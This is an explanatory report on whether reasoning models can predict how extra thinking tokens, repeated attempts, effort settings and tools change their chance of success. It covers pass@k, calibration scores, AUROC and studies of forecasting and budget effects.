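# Whether reasoning models can predict how extra thinking, attempts and tools change their chance of success

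## Success at a given budget, and how a forecast of it is scored

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. This working consists of thinking tokens, which are words or fragments of words that the model writes one at a time. On a hard mathematics problem, the model may try an approach, run into a contradiction, start again and check the result before writing the answer that the user sees. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, a response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of thinking tokens. Users pay for these tokens and wait while the model writes them, but OpenAI does not show users the text.

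More thinking, repeated attempts and tools such as a code interpreter often raise a model's chance of answering correctly, but how much they help varies enormously from task to task. A model that could predict the effect could save its users from wasting compute, and could turn down tasks it couldn't finish with any practical amount of compute. To test whether models can do this, researchers ask them for probabilities of success and compare the answers with what happens. The comparison needs some care because the chance of success on a task changes with the budget.

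### Thinking, attempts and tools

The budget is the compute a model may use on a task at answer time. It is measured in thinking tokens, attempts or tool calls, depending on how the model uses it.

A user can limit thinking with a hard cap on tokens. If the model reaches the cap while still thinking, the response stops, sometimes before any visible answer, and the user still pays for it. The more common control is an effort setting, which OpenAI offers in steps from none through low, medium and high to max. Effort is looser than a cap. Anthropic's *Effort* page calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude models still think about a difficult problem, but less than at high effort.

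The same effort level can mean different things on different models. Anthropic warns that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 produces a different amount of thinking than the same level on Claude Sonnet 5. Mistral's reasoning models have only two levels, none and high, so Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, converts every request from minimal to max into "high". A forecast of success "at high effort" therefore refers to one model's version of high effort.

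An agent is a model that works through a task with tools. It can run code, search the web or edit files, then read the result and carry on. The natural unit for its tool budget is the tool call. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave each model 70 tool calls per software-repair task. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, a model at higher effort also reads more files and verifies more of its work, so turning up an agent's effort raises at least two budgets, thinking and tool calls.

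Finally, the user can have the model attempt the same task several times from scratch. A model's output is partly random, so the attempts differ. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, if p is 20%, pass@5 is about 67%.

In practice nobody knows p. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) credits the usual solution to Chen and colleagues' 2021 paper on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. The experimenter runs n attempts, with n at least as large as k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

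pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. With two successes in eight attempts, this gives a pass@4 of 79%. Putting the observed rate of 2/8 straight into the earlier formula gives 68%, and simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirm that the shortcut is biased.

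Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, but it doesn't measure whether anyone could identify the correct one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, show how many correct answers can be lost in that selection. They tested different ways of choosing one program to submit from saved sets of candidates written by five models. When the model that wrote the programs judged them, 376 of 500 submissions were correct, compared with 453 when a simple rule chose the program that passed the most public example tests.

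### The success curve

A task's success curve plots a model's probability of solving the task against the budget. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) assumes that each run needs some number of tokens to reach a solution, and that this number varies from run to run. The height of the curve at a given cap is then the chance that a solution fits under the cap, multiplied by the model's success probability with unlimited tokens. The paper also assumes that the curve never falls, since a model with a longer allowance can always reproduce a shorter chain of thought. But a real model with more room may not stop where it would have stopped with less, and Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, recorded many tasks that models solved at lower effort and failed at higher effort.

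The measured effect of a larger thinking budget on accuracy varies widely. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found that accuracy was essentially flat from 256 thinking tokens upwards on two standard maths problem sets, GSM8K and MATH-500. *CurveBench* (2026) asked a small vision model, Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking, to work out which closed curves in a picture lie inside which others. On the easier set, doubling the token cap from about 8,000 to about 16,000 raised accuracy from 2.8% to 21.7%.

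Both results are averages over many tasks, as are nearly all reported success curves, so they don't show how the chance of success varies from task to task. A score of 50% may mean that the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, or that it has an even chance on each. A good forecaster could predict every outcome in the first case, but could do no better than say 50% for every task in the second. Telling the two apart takes many runs of each task, since even ten attempts at a task with a true success rate of 50% give an estimate with a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Sun and colleagues ran ten attempts per problem on a mathematics competition, but only one per effort level on long agentic tasks because of the cost.

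The curve also depends on how the experimenter varies the budget. *LLM Complexity* (2026) has the model write one 16,000-token chain of thought, cuts it off at various points from 1,000 tokens on, and asks for an answer at each cut. This is a form of budget forcing, which makes a model think for a set length by cutting off its reasoning or by adding a word such as "Wait" when it would otherwise stop. Cutting a single chain isolates the effect of length because all the answers come from the same reasoning, but a model told it had only 1,000 tokens might have reasoned differently.

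In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly over millions of tokens. They counted a run as successful from its first correct submission onwards, so the measured success rate could not fall as the budget grew. When they instead scored runs without feedback by the first or last submission, solve rates were lower on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on a set of medical questions, where models reached a correct answer and then changed it.

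The question "can the model do this task?" has no answer until someone specifies a budget. As McFadyen and colleagues point out, a failure may mean only that the model ran out of tokens. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that a player has to work out without instructions, shows how much the settings matter. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. It scored 35.2% with thinking set to none, so a higher effort level does not guarantee a higher score. In a different harness (the software that passes information between model and game), which preserved the model's earlier reasoning, it scored 98.0% at low effort. These scores reward playing in few moves as well as finishing, so they are not pure success rates. Newer models have also surpassed them, and ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 100%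 in November 2026. Still, any answer to "can GPT-6 Astra play these games?" would have had to specify the effort and the harness. Yang and colleagues define the success rate as a function of the model, the procedure, the tasks, the information available, the environment, the harness and the budget, rather than as an intrinsic property of the model.

The capability boundary at a given budget is the set of tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. This set changes with the budget. Papers use the term differently. *AGPO* (2026) measures a model's "reasoning capability boundary" by pass@k with a large k, which includes tasks the model solves only rarely. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) uses "capability boundary" for the limit of what a model can solve reliably. A task with a 5% success rate is inside the boundary as *AGPO* defines it but outside the one in *Stop Before You Fail*.

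Tasks that always succeed or always fail are easy to forecast once they are identified. Most of the difficulty is in forecasting the tasks in between. It is also hard to prove that a task will always fail. According to *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), 256 failures in 256 attempts show only that the chance of success is below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence.

### Scoring a forecast

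In-advance confidence is the probability of success a model gives before attempting a task, such as "60% that I will fix this bug". After-the-fact confidence is the probability it gives, after answering, that its answer is right, such as "85% that this fix works". Barkan and colleagues, who draw this distinction, switched off the models' thinking for forecasts on one-step tasks, because a model could otherwise solve the task in its hidden thinking and report a result instead of a forecast.

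One outcome cannot show that a forecast of 70% was wrong. Scoring takes many forecasts, and the usual scores measure different things.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 200 answers a 70% chance of being right and about 140 are right, it is well calibrated on those answers.

The overconfidence gap is average confidence minus average accuracy. A model that averages 80% confidence and gets 65% right has a gap of 15 points. A negative gap means underconfidence. Errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to a hundred answers and 40% to another hundred, and gets 60 right in each group. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so its gap is zero, although its confidence is 20 points off in both groups.

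Expected calibration error (ECE) is meant to detect this. The experimenter groups answers with similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, weighting each group by its size. In the case just given, the ECE is 20 points. The result depends somewhat on how the experimenter chooses the groups, and errors can still cancel out within a group.

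Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures, whatever its average level. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen success higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model that gives 60% to every task it later solves and 50% to every task it later fails has a perfect AUROC of 1 but is badly calibrated. A model that gives every task 70% and solves 70% of them is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

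### Two tasks at three budgets

Suppose half the tasks in a test are like A, which the model nearly always solves, and half are like B, which needs a lot of thinking. The model forecasts a 70% chance of success on every task, whatever the budget.

| | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, task A | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Success rate, task B | 5% | 50% | 90% |
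| Average success rate | 47.5% | 72.5% | 92.5% |
| Overconfidence gap of a constant 70% | +22.5 points | −2.5 points | −22.5 points |
| AUROC of a perfect forecaster | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The same forecast is overconfident by 22.5 points at 1,000 tokens, nearly right at 8,000 and underconfident by 22.5 points at 64,000. A study that tested only one of these budgets would present a result that depends on the budget as a general trait of the model. The forecast is nearly right at 8,000 tokens partly because its errors happen to offset each other. It is 25 points too low for A and 20 too high for B. ECE doesn't detect these errors either, because both forecasts are 70% and fall in the same group.

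AUROC can fall as the budget grows even when the forecasts are ideal. The bottom row of the table is for a forecaster that gives the true probability of success for each task at each budget, and its AUROC still drops from 0.93 to 0.59. At 64,000 tokens the model solves both kinds of task nearly every time, and the few remaining failures are mostly chance, so even the true probabilities do little to distinguish successes from failures. A falling AUROC at larger budgets is therefore weak evidence of worse self-knowledge unless the study also accounts for the changed mix of successes and failures.

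The chance of success also depends on how the budget is divided. One attempt at task B with up to 8,000 tokens succeeds 50% of the time, while eight independent attempts with up to 1,000 tokens each, the same total budget, have a pass@8 of 34%.

### Three separate questions

Whether a model "knows what it can do" involves three questions, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another. *BAGEN* (2026), a test of budget awareness in agents, provides some evidence for treating such abilities as distinct. It separately scores whether a model can tell if a task is feasible, whether it spots failure early, and whether its numerical ranges contain the true value. No model led on all of these. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Google's Gemini was the best judge of feasibility, but its ranges were the least accurate, containing the true value only 8.8% of the time.

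When a model forecasts its success at a stated budget, it is predicting the level of one point on the curve of success against budget. Such forecasts can be scored directly with calibration, ECE and AUROC, provided the model knew the budget when it made them.

A forecast can be scored on whether it predicts the slope, which is the gain in success from a larger budget. Someone deciding whether to pay for more thinking needs to know this gain. Going from 1,000 tokens to 8,000 adds 45 points on task B and 5 on task A, but the constant forecast of 70% implies no gain on either. A model that forecast 15%, 60% and 100% for task B at the three budgets would be overconfident by 10 points each time but would predict the gain from each increase exactly.

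Once the model has a finished answer to inspect, its confidence in that answer can be compared with its accuracy at each budget. Longer reasoning can make the model more confident without making it more accurate. On task A, thinking for 64,000 tokens instead of 8,000 doesn't improve accuracy, so any rise in average confidence raises the overconfidence gap (average confidence minus accuracy). The gap can also shrink without the model getting better at judging its answers. If it gave 90% to every finished answer on the mixed test, its gap would go from 42.5 points at 1,000 tokens to minus 2.5 at 64,000, purely because accuracy rose from 47.5% to 92.5%.

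## How success changes with more thinking time

As a model thinks longer, its success rate often rises steeply at first, then levels off and sometimes falls. To forecast its success with a new thinking budget, the model has to predict this curve. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, the steep rise ended anywhere from a few hundred thinking tokens to more than ten thousand, depending on the task, the model's training and how the experimenter made the model think longer.

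### Early gains, plateaus and declines

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used budget forcing to hold two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, to 32 thinking lengths between 500 and 16,000 tokens. They tested both on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. DeepSeek-R1-32B got 28.2% right with 500 tokens, 46.5% with 4,000 and 53.8% with 8,000. Its accuracy peaked at 55.8% with 12,000 tokens and fell to 54.9% with 16,000.

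Accuracy peaked earlier on easier problems. On MATH-500, which grades its problems from level 1 to level 5, accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens on levels 1 and 2 but kept improving up to about 8,000 tokens on level 5.

One reason is that extra thinking can correct a wrong answer but can also replace a right one. Suppose a model is right on a share p of tasks before it thinks further, and that further thinking repairs a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share d of its right ones. The change in accuracy is

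(1 − p)r − pd,

which is positive only when p is below r/(r + d). Yang and colleagues use this identity for models that critique and revise their answers, but it holds for any extra thinking. If r is 20% and d is 5%, more thinking adds 12.5 points on tasks where the model starts at 30% and costs 2.5 points where it starts at 90%. Easy problems can therefore peak sooner even if the model is no more likely to spoil an easy answer than a hard one.

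Zhou and colleagues found large early gains, but their evidence for a later decline is weak. On 60 problems, a fall of 0.9 percentage points is about half a problem. The counts of changed answers are also inconsistent with the size of the test. Between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, they count 142 changes from wrong to right on AIME and 31 from right to wrong. With one answer per problem at each length, that would be a net gain of 111 problems, which is more than the test contains. They also report that accuracy fell in runs that grew long without being forced to, but models tend to write more on harder problems, so that comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty.

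*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* measured the flat curves on routine mathematics with a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The model ran with hard caps of 256 to 4,096 thinking tokens, and in an "uncapped" condition with a ceiling of 10,000 tokens. The estimated saturation point, the smallest cap that gives at least 95% of uncapped accuracy, was 256 tokens for both GSM8K and MATH-500. The MATH-500 estimate is imprecise because its 95% confidence interval covers the whole range of caps, from 256 to 4,096 tokens. The cap also applied only to thinking, so the model could keep working in its visible answer.

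On AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, the same model never reached a stable level. Without a cap, 56.5% of its runs finished, using about 4,100 tokens on average, and 96.5% of those gave the right answer. The other 43.5% were still going at 10,000 tokens, and only 11.5% of them were right. The overall accuracy of 59.5% is therefore far from the accuracy of either group. A good forecaster would have to predict which runs finish. Difficulty is a poor guide to this, since a problem's position in the exam, where later problems are harder, explained less than 19% of the variation.

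### Effort settings

An effort setting changes how a model reasons but, unlike a hard cap, doesn't limit the length of its reasoning. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, a 2026 study of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, found that the setting shifted the overall amount of thinking, but the models still used more tokens on harder arithmetic problems at low, medium and high effort.

The amount of thinking an effort label stands for can differ greatly between models. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) measured average thinking at each effort level on a language task. The average never fell when effort went up, but GPT-5.2 reached 7,611 tokens at its xhigh setting, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 1,076 at max. A plot of success against effort level therefore doesn't show how much thinking each step adds, and a step that barely raises a model's accuracy may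 have added little thinking.

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) compared effort levels on 11 models, using 820 problems that require several kinds of reasoning but little specialist knowledge. It reports ability in logits, a scale based on the logarithm of the odds. Raising effort from low to high added 0.92 logits for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.74 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.62 for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4 Pro, raising effort from high to xhigh added only 0.012, well within the margin of error.

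The same gain in logits changes a score by different amounts depending on where the score starts. If a problem's score moves one logit for each logit of ability, a 0.92-logit gain in ability raises an expected score of 50% to about 72%, but raises 5% only to about 12% and 95% to about 98%. Even if a model could predict exactly how much a higher effort level would improve its general ability, it would still need to estimate its starting score on a particular task to predict the gain there.

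The gains also depended on the kind of problem, and the kind that gains most from one increase in effort may gain least from the next. Going from low to medium effort helped most on spatial and intuitive problems, by 0.42 logits on average, and least on problems about following constraints, by 0.17. From medium to high, the spatial gain shrank to about 0.12, while constraint problems gained another 0.21.

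GIM's scoring excludes truncated and empty responses rather than counting them as failures. This makes sense for estimating ability, but a user who gets no answer still has an unsolved task. At xhigh effort, 2.3% of GPT-5.4's attempts were truncated or empty, enough to pull its raw average slightly below its average at high effort.

### Training at a fixed budget

A model's training can also determine where its curve flattens. Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training reinforces the attempts that reach a correct answer. They cap the length of each attempt to limit the cost. An attempt that hits the cap before giving an answer usually earns no reward, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point.

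In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models this way, then tested them at other budgets. The table gives AIME accuracy for one of them, Qwen3.5-4B, before and after various kinds of training.

| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.3% | 9.2% | 34.2% | 78.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 8,000-token cap | 22.7% | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
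| The same, but with an answer forced at the cap | 0.1% | 7.0% | 31.6% | 77.2% |
| Imitating its own naturally short solutions | 0.3% | 7.8% | 30.3% | 83.0% |
| Imitating its own solutions cut off at 4,000 tokens | 7.1% | 18.5% | 26.1% | 40.4% |

Training with the cap raised accuracy by 41 points when the model could write up to 8,000 tokens, but lowered it by 22 points when the limit was 64,000. With the 64,000-token limit, models trained with this cap averaged about 6,000 tokens on AIME, compared with about 27,000 for the original model. The same reversal, from a gain at the lower limit to a loss at the higher one, appeared in all 18 main training runs, which covered three model families, two caps per family and three random seeds.

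Both versions in the bottom two rows learned from correct solutions of at most about 4,000 tokens. Accuracy at large budgets held up when those solutions had ended naturally but collapsed when the experimenters had cut them short. Short examples alone therefore don't explain the loss. It occurs only if the training signal rewards stopping at a limit or penalises going past it.

Making the model think longer after training did not restore the lost accuracy. Zavidnyi and colleagues took a version trained with a 4,000-token cap, removed its final answer and added "Wait", up to four times. This added about 2,600 tokens but did not improve accuracy on AIME at the 64,000-token budget. The loss was much smaller on other tasks. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the version trained with an 8,000-token cap scored only 2.2 points below the original while writing less than half as much.

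All three models are small, with four to five billion active parameters, so the size of the effect in frontier models is unknown. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that training with an explicit effort setting may prevent the effect, because the model could learn to treat the limit as one condition among several. Still, a forecast for the trained model based on how the original model responded to more thinking would have been badly wrong.

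### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported that reasoning models think less once a puzzle becomes too hard for them. They tested five models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which moving a stack of n disks between pegs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The larger models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

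As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more and their accuracy declined gradually. Near the size where accuracy fell to almost zero, they began to write less, although most of the allowance was still unused. This drop in length was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Critics objected that some of the puzzles were impossible. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat while following a rule about who may be together. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those cases, but noted that the models already failed with three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves.

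Another objection was that the test measured how well models write long lists. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They succeeded with high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, whereas the full list would have 32,767 moves. This preliminary test shows that the models knew the method, but it doesn't explain why they failed with eight disks, which take only 255 moves. Shojaee and colleagues reported that the first error with eight disks typically came around move 40, long before the models reached the token limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) retested puzzles of up to eight disks with 30,000 tokens and also concluded that the token limit was not the main constraint.

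The finding that thinking drops has held up despite these objections, but the reason for the drop remains unclear. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* observed it too and suggested that the models implicitly recognised that they could not finish. That would be a crude form of self-assessment. But Shojaee and colleagues did not ask the models to estimate their chance of success, and a model might also write less because it has switched from listing moves to describing a method.

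Newer models do not follow one pattern. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on puzzles graded from trivial to very hard for humans. As the puzzles got harder, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%, and three other models fell to 1% or less. All four wrote more on harder puzzles, with their average output rising from 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000.

*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) found that, on very hard mathematics, some models used fewer tokens on the hardest level than on the easiest. In failed runs, Claude Opus 4.6's average fell from 101,700 tokens on the easiest level to 73,900 on the hardest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 31,300 to 19,900. These models seemed to abandon each approach sooner. Across all its runs, however, Kimi K2.6 used slightly more tokens on the hardest level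 than on the easiest.

Without tools, models still become less accurate as problems get larger. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) gave models part of a hidden logical formula and some data, and asked for the next term. At high effort, Sol 5.6 solved ten out of ten cases with 15 known terms, and Opus 4.8 solved six. With 127 known terms, each solved three out of a hundred cases, but both solved nearly all of them when they could run code.

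### Differences between models and methods

Two models with similar scores at a small budget can respond very differently to a larger one. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) had two small open models solve problems from the MATH collection from scratch, with four attempts at each budget. On the problems that each model did not solve almost immediately, Ministral-3 3B solved none at 1,024 tokens and 79% at 8,192, while Gemma-4 E4B stayed between 10% and 12%. This difference was hard to predict from the failures at 1,024 tokens, because having too few tokens caused most of Ministral's failures but not most of Gemma's.

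Large commercial models differ in the same way. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) tested them on pictures of mazes. GPT-5.4 solved 12 with no thinking, 85 at low effort and 91 at medium, while the Claude models solved between two and six at every setting. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) raised effort from the lowest to the highest level on 125 interactive visual puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 29.6% to 74.4% and GPT-6 Astra from 67.2% to 83.2%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed between 29.6% and 33.6%. A model's total thinking was a poor guide to its success. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra used an average of 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3, which has no medium setting and ran at high, used 24,015 and solved fewer than half as many puzzles.

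The result also depends on how a model spends the extra compute. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published a comparison of several methods on 350 tasks. They counted every call to the model against the budget, including calls that judge or criticise an answer. A single attempt could use up to 131,072 tokens in mathematics and programming, and up to 393,216 in tasks that involve acting in apps or at a command line. The other procedures could use two or four times as much:

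- Parallel@2 writes two answers and keeps one by a simple rule, such as which program passes more public tests.
- Parallel@4 writes three answers and has the same model choose between them.
- Revise@4 has the model criticise its answer and then revise it.

On app and command-line tasks, where an action can't always be undone, the parallel methods compared plans before carrying one out, and Revise@4 reviewed progress every two steps. The table shows the average percentage-point change in success compared with a single attempt. The parallel columns cover five cheaper models (three on command-line tasks), and the revision column covers two.

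| Tasks | Parallel@2 | Parallel@4 | Revise@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| Apps | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Command line | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

The loss of 8.6 points in programming came mostly from runs in which the judging step returned no choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points, with no extra compute. A forecast that quadrupling the budget will help could therefore be right or wrong on the same programming task, depending on what the software does when the judging step returns no choice. On the app tasks, two of the models often failed to complete the planning procedure, so their results are weak evidence about the value of comparing plans. The budgets are upper limits rather than amounts used, and Yang and colleagues caution that their results do not trace a full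 curve of accuracy against budget.

Even where extra compute helped, using a stronger model was sometimes better value. In mathematics, Parallel@4 raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score from 46 to 52 correct answers out of 60, but it also raised the average cost per problem from 5.1 to 17.6 cents at peak prices. Claude Opus 5.5 got 57 right in single attempts at 10.3 cents each.

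## Forecasts made before thinking begins

A forecast of success is most useful before the model has used its budget. Most experimenters switch thinking off for the forecast so that the model can't solve the task first and report the result. The model then has less compute for the forecast than it may have for the attempt, so a poor forecast may reflect either poor self-knowledge or too little compute to work out an estimate.

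### Keeping the forecast separate from the attempt

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which predates reasoning models, studied whether a model can estimate its chance of answering a question before it produces any answer. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) reports that the 2022 study got better estimates from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, than from training the model to write its estimates out.

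Yax and colleagues used the same approach on ten open models, which answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04), while estimates read from a probe after training had a correlation of 0.73. These estimates followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on other topics they followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one option. A question on which a model reliably picked the same wrong option therefore got a high forecast. Such forecasts describe the answer a model would give immediately, and would miss any change that thinking makes.

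Models sometimes keep reasoning after thinking is switched off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models told not to think still do so by writing text before the answer. Experimenters can limit this by allowing only a very short reply, as Yax and colleagues did when they gave their untrained models five tokens to state a number.

Evidence is mixed on how much a lack of thinking harms a forecast. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models on a game in which characters move objects between containers while others are out of the room. A player who has left may no longer know what a container holds, and should then ask a teammate, even though asking carries a penalty. Without thinking, no model was notably better than chance at recognising when it lacked this knowledge, but with thinking, several recent models did as well as humans. Noticing missing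 information is different from judging whether one can solve a problem, but the result suggests that forecasts made without thinking may understate what models can work out about themselves.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found much less difference in a forecasting model called EF-32B, whose stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning (rank correlation of 0.90 across questions). Reasoning also added little to this model's accuracy. Having to forecast before thinking is likely to matter more on tasks where thinking greatly raises the chance of success, which are also the tasks where a forecast of the gain would be most valuable.

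### Coding tasks and costly contracts

In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues published three experiments on how confident models are before attempting a task. In the simplest, Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, and separately attempted the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning they were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Llama and GPT models were not consistently better forecasters. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and AUROC tended to improve, although most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

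In this experiment, Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning models' thinking budget to zero for both the forecast and the attempt, including for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1. The forecast and the attempt therefore had similar compute, but because the results cover only success at zero thinking tokens, they do not measure whether models foresee the benefit of thinking.

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model work contracts in sequences of nine, with one BigCodeBench task per contract. The model could decline a contract or accept it, gaining $1 for success or losing $1 for failure. Earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in view, so the model could learn from them. The researchers ran 512 sequences and chose the tasks so that each had a 50% chance of being one the model could solve.

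If a model accepts a share a of the contracts it can fulfil and a share b of those it can't, its expected profit per contract is (a − b)/2 dollars. A perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents, and a model that accepts everything would earn nothing. A model that accepts 95% of the contracts it can fulfil and 85% of the others earns 5 cents per contract. If it becomes more cautious and accepts 70% and 30% instead, it earns 20 cents. Greater caution can therefore raise profit even if the model gets no better at ranking the tasks.

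Claude Sonnet 3.5 followed this pattern. By the fifth contract it accepted only about half of the offers, and its profit rose although its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more. But every model remained overconfident on average, forecasting success more than half the time after failing about half of the contracts in view. The models' choices nearly maximised expected utility given their stated probabilities, so their losses came mainly from the forecasts. Thinking was off in this experiment too.

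The third experiment could allow thinking because its tasks were too long to solve in hidden reasoning. Five OpenAI and five Claude configurations worked on 499 software-repair tasks from SWE-Bench Verified. After each tool call, the model estimated its chance of succeeding within the 70-call limit. Four configurations used thinking: o1, GPT-5.1 at medium effort, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 with 4,096 thinking tokens each.

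The reasoning models did about as well as the non-reasoning models or worse, on both overconfidence and AUROC, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to forecast better. All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Four of the ten configurations had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting an answer than after the first tool call.

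The experiment tested some models both with and without thinking, so it comes close to comparing forecasts at different budgets. However, each configuration forecast only its own success, so a model with thinking switched off never predicted how well it would do with 4,096 tokens. The experiment also provides little evidence about larger tool budgets, because the 70-call limit rarely constrained the models.

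### Forecasts of attempts that include reasoning

In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) let models reason while attempting a problem but not while making the forecast. They gave each of nine models 100 problems involving text, code or images. For each problem, they first prompted the model for a gut-feeling score between 0 and 1, forbidding any calculation or partial answer. The model then wrote out its reasoning and an answer.

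| Model | AUROC of the forecast | ECE of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 46.5 points |
| Trinity | 0.81 | 58.4 points |
| GPT-OSS | 0.76 | 49.5 points |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.75 | 36.9 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.72 | 16.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.66 | 15.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | at least 0.60 | 13.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.55 to 0.60 | 54.1 points |
| Gemma 4 | 0.53 | 46.6 points |

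Most of the models could partly tell which problems they would solve before working on them. Their stated probabilities were often far from their success rates, and the models with the best discrimination were not the best calibrated. With only 100 problems per model, an AUROC near 0.7 is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction. Trinity's AUROC is even less certain because it solved only four problems. Its ECE must come almost entirely from overconfidence, since a model that is right 4% of the time can't be underconfident by more than four points.

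Models usually judged their success better after attempting the problem. Of the seven models with exact figures, five had a higher AUROC when they rated their finished answers than when they forecast beforehand, while Gemini 3 Flash and Trinity had a lower one. The test is an imperfect measure of foresight because the forecasting prompt named no budget, so the model could not know how much thinking it would be allowed. The solving prompt also included the earlier forecast, which could have influenced the attempt.

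Models may give better forecasts when asked about something other than their confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their effort, ability, understanding and confidence, among other things, from 1 to 10 on 38 kinds of task in eight domains. Ratings of effort or ability generally predicted failure better than confidence did. On the harder tasks, using each model's best rating instead of its confidence raised AUROC by an average of 6.7 points for proprietary models and 8.9 for open ones. Bhattacharyya and colleagues picked each model's best rating after seeing the results, so these gains overstate what a user would get from choosing one rating in advance. Effort was most useful on tasks that need several steps of reasoning, while confidence and ability did better on recall.

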